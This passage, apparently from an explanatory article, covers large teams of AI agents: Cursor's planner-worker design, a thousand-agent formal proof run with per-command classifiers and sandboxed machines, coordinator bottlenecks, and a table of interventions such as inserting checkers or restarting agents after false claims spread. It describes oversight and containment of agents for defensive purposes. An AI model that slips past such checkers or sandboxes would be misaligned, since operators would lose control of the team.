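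These models are about a year old, and a bigger change since then is the size of teams. Kim and colleagues extrapolated from teams of a few agents that ten would need about 157 turns per task. They concluded that in teams of more than three or four, each agent would have too little budget left for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) put the best size for building web applications at around eight agents, where token use per agent was lowest. That measure doesn't reflect the quality of the applications, and total token use kept rising as the team grew. Neither result rules out much larger teams with bigger budgets, especially if most agents never communicate with one another.

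#### Cursor's planners and workers

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how the coding-tool company Cursor ran hundreds of agents on one project. In the first version, all agents had equal status. They claimed tasks in a shared file and used locks to avoid choosing the same task. Agents held the locks too long, failed to release them or crashed while holding them, and some changed the file without a lock. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three.

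Cursor then replaced the locks that had caused the waiting with version checks, which were simpler and more reliable. But this change did not give any agent the job of tackling difficult tasks. The agents still avoided them and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a whole feature.

The third version gave agents separate roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and can start more planners for specific areas. Workers each complete one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Willison, who linked to the account in January 2026, compared this design with how Claude Code uses subagents.

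With this arrangement, hundreds of workers sent changes to the same branch with few conflicts. They wrote more than a million lines of a web browser in close to a week. Lin gives no test results for the browser and no controlled comparison of the three versions, so the account shows that such a team can keep working but not how good its code was. Some agents still ran far too long, and planners did not resume automatically when their tasks were finished.

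Anthropic similarly reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can use one another like tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but have more trouble as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Lin also found that prompts mattered more than the models or the harness, whereas prescribed roles made little difference in Anthropic's game-building experiment. The results may differ because Cursor's prompts came with a working division of tasks.

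#### One lead and 999 helpers

The largest of these teams, which reproduced the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, had one lead and 999 helpers. Zhang, Peng and colleagues told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. Each agent had its own Git branch and its own virtual machine without internet access. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran.

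The separate machines prevented shortages of memory, disk space or processing power. On a single shared machine, such shortages forced more than half of the runs with 100 agents to stop or restart.

The team finished in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's first formal proof, in September 2026, had taken dozens of agents 11 days and about six billion output tokens. The new team used a third as many tokens, roughly two million per agent, and its proof was one-seventh as long. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the arrangement, because the new team also had a newer model and started with 47 proved results from the first project.

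Both projects needed a common record of the work. Columbia DAPLab (2026) reports that early attempts at the first proof failed because agents lost track of the project's state and duplicated work. A platform called Prove2Me solved this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on. Any agent could query the graph for unproved statements that were ready to work on. In the November run, the agents had to organise a common record themselves in a general database.

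This arrangement suits formal proofs unusually well because, unlike a market analysis, they go through a final check. A false note in the database could mislead many helpers, but the proof checker would still reject a proof that relied on it.

Results from newer teams therefore contradict the idea of a fixed limit of a handful of agents, but they are consistent with Kim and colleagues' main finding that a team helps when the work divides into separate parts. They don't show that a thousand agents are worth their cost on other kinds of work.

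### What a central coordinator costs

Both large teams put someone in charge of dividing the work. This has four main costs, each of which an operator can reduce.

A lead agent can become a bottleneck when many helpers depend on it. If each of 999 helpers asked one question an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, the lead would need more than eight hours to answer one hour's questions. A shared database lets helpers find most answers themselves. Sub-planners can also share the lead's work. If no planner directs more than ten agents, 111 planners on three levels can direct 1,000 workers. Cursor tried a separate integrator to control quality and resolve conflicts, then removed it because it caused more bottlenecks than it solved, and workers could already handle conflicts themselves.

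**The coordinator is a single point of failure.** If it stops, no agent is assigned new work, and if it adopts a false claim, it may pass the claim to every other agent. The orchestrator can start a replacement if the plan and task list are kept outside the coordinator's context. Errors planted in coordinators have higher infection rates than errors planted in other agents, so when only some messages can be checked, the coordinator's outgoing messages are the best ones to check.

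Each handover loses some detail, which was also Cognition's objection to parallel agents. If each handover preserves 95% of the important details, three in a row preserve about 86%. The remedy is again to pass on the full record, although workers may still not know which details matter.

**Shared errors.** If the coordinator misunderstands the request, the product will be wrong even if every worker does its part correctly. A second agent running the same model may misread the request in the same way, so tests, source documents or a person provide a more independent check. A stronger coordinator is not always the best remedy. In three pairs of web search tests by Kim and colleagues, a weak coordinator with strong workers scored two to five points higher than a strong coordinator with weak workers, although gaps that small may be due to chance.

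### Changing the arrangement during a run

The orchestrator can change the arrangement during a run. Zhang, Yue and He don't specify what should trigger a change, and both Xie et al. and Kim et al. kept each arrangement fixed, so the triggers below are starting points to adjust with experience.

| Change | Trigger | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cut a link | one agent's messages repeatedly contain claims that later checks disprove, or two agents keep reversing each other's work | useful messages stop too |
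| Insert a checker | an unverified claim is about to reach several agents or lead to an irreversible action | delay and tokens |
| Merge two roles | two agents spend more turns messaging each other than working, or their parts keep failing only when combined | less parallel work and a longer context |
| Switch to sequence | the same two tasks clash a second time | the running times add up |
| Restart from a clean state | a false claim has entered several agents' contexts, or a full cycle has produced no verified progress | work since the last good snapshot |

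Cutting one link does little in a dense discussion. In the earlier example with three convinced neighbours, removing one lowers the chance of adoption from 78% to 64%. Keeping all three but adding a checker that halves each message's chance of being adopted lowers the overall chance to 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. Cutting a link helps more when it is the only route for a claim, such as the link from a mistaken worker to the coordinator. The orchestrator must also block indirect routes, because agents can keep exchanging claims through a shared file. If two agents have been reversing each other's work, the orchestrator must also stop one of them from writing to the disputed item.

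A checker needs the authority to hold a message back and a source of evidence other than the agents' own statements. It should also work quickly, since late corrections can make a group swing back and forth. An operator can start by checking the coordinator's messages and extend the checks to the workers' messages if errors still get through.

Merging roles means giving one agent both tasks, both sets of instructions and the verified results so far. The PlanCraft team, for example, should have been a single agent from the start. The orchestrator should not merge an author with its reviewer just because they exchange many messages, since the team would lose its independent check.

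To run two clashing tasks in sequence, the orchestrator lets one agent finish and merge its work before the other rereads the shared state and continues. Other tasks don't have to wait. If the two tasks still clash when run in sequence, timing was not the cause.

A restart has to remove the false claim from the agents' contexts as well as from the files. Otherwise, an agent that remembers the "new server" may write it back. The orchestrator can proceed as follows:

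1. Pause the affected agents and their background jobs.
2. Use the log to find where the claim first appeared, and restore the last snapshot from before that point.
3. Keep later results only if they pass their checks without relying on the claim.
4. Reverse any effects outside the snapshot, or hand them to a person if no compensating action exists.
5. Start new agents with the original request, the verified results and a note of what went wrong.

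Cursor regularly restarts its agents because they drift from their goal and lose track of the wider project. Restarting at the end of a cycle wastes less work than restarting in the middle, so an orchestrator can wait for the cycle to end if an agent's error isn't spreading or causing harm.

Changes to the arrangement need a dwell time too. If a new checker's effect on the error rate takes ten minutes to show, an orchestrator that reacts every two minutes could cut links, merge roles and restart the team before it knows whether the checker worked. The orchestrator should make one change at a time, unless it has to stop immediate harm, and record the previous arrangement so it can restore it.
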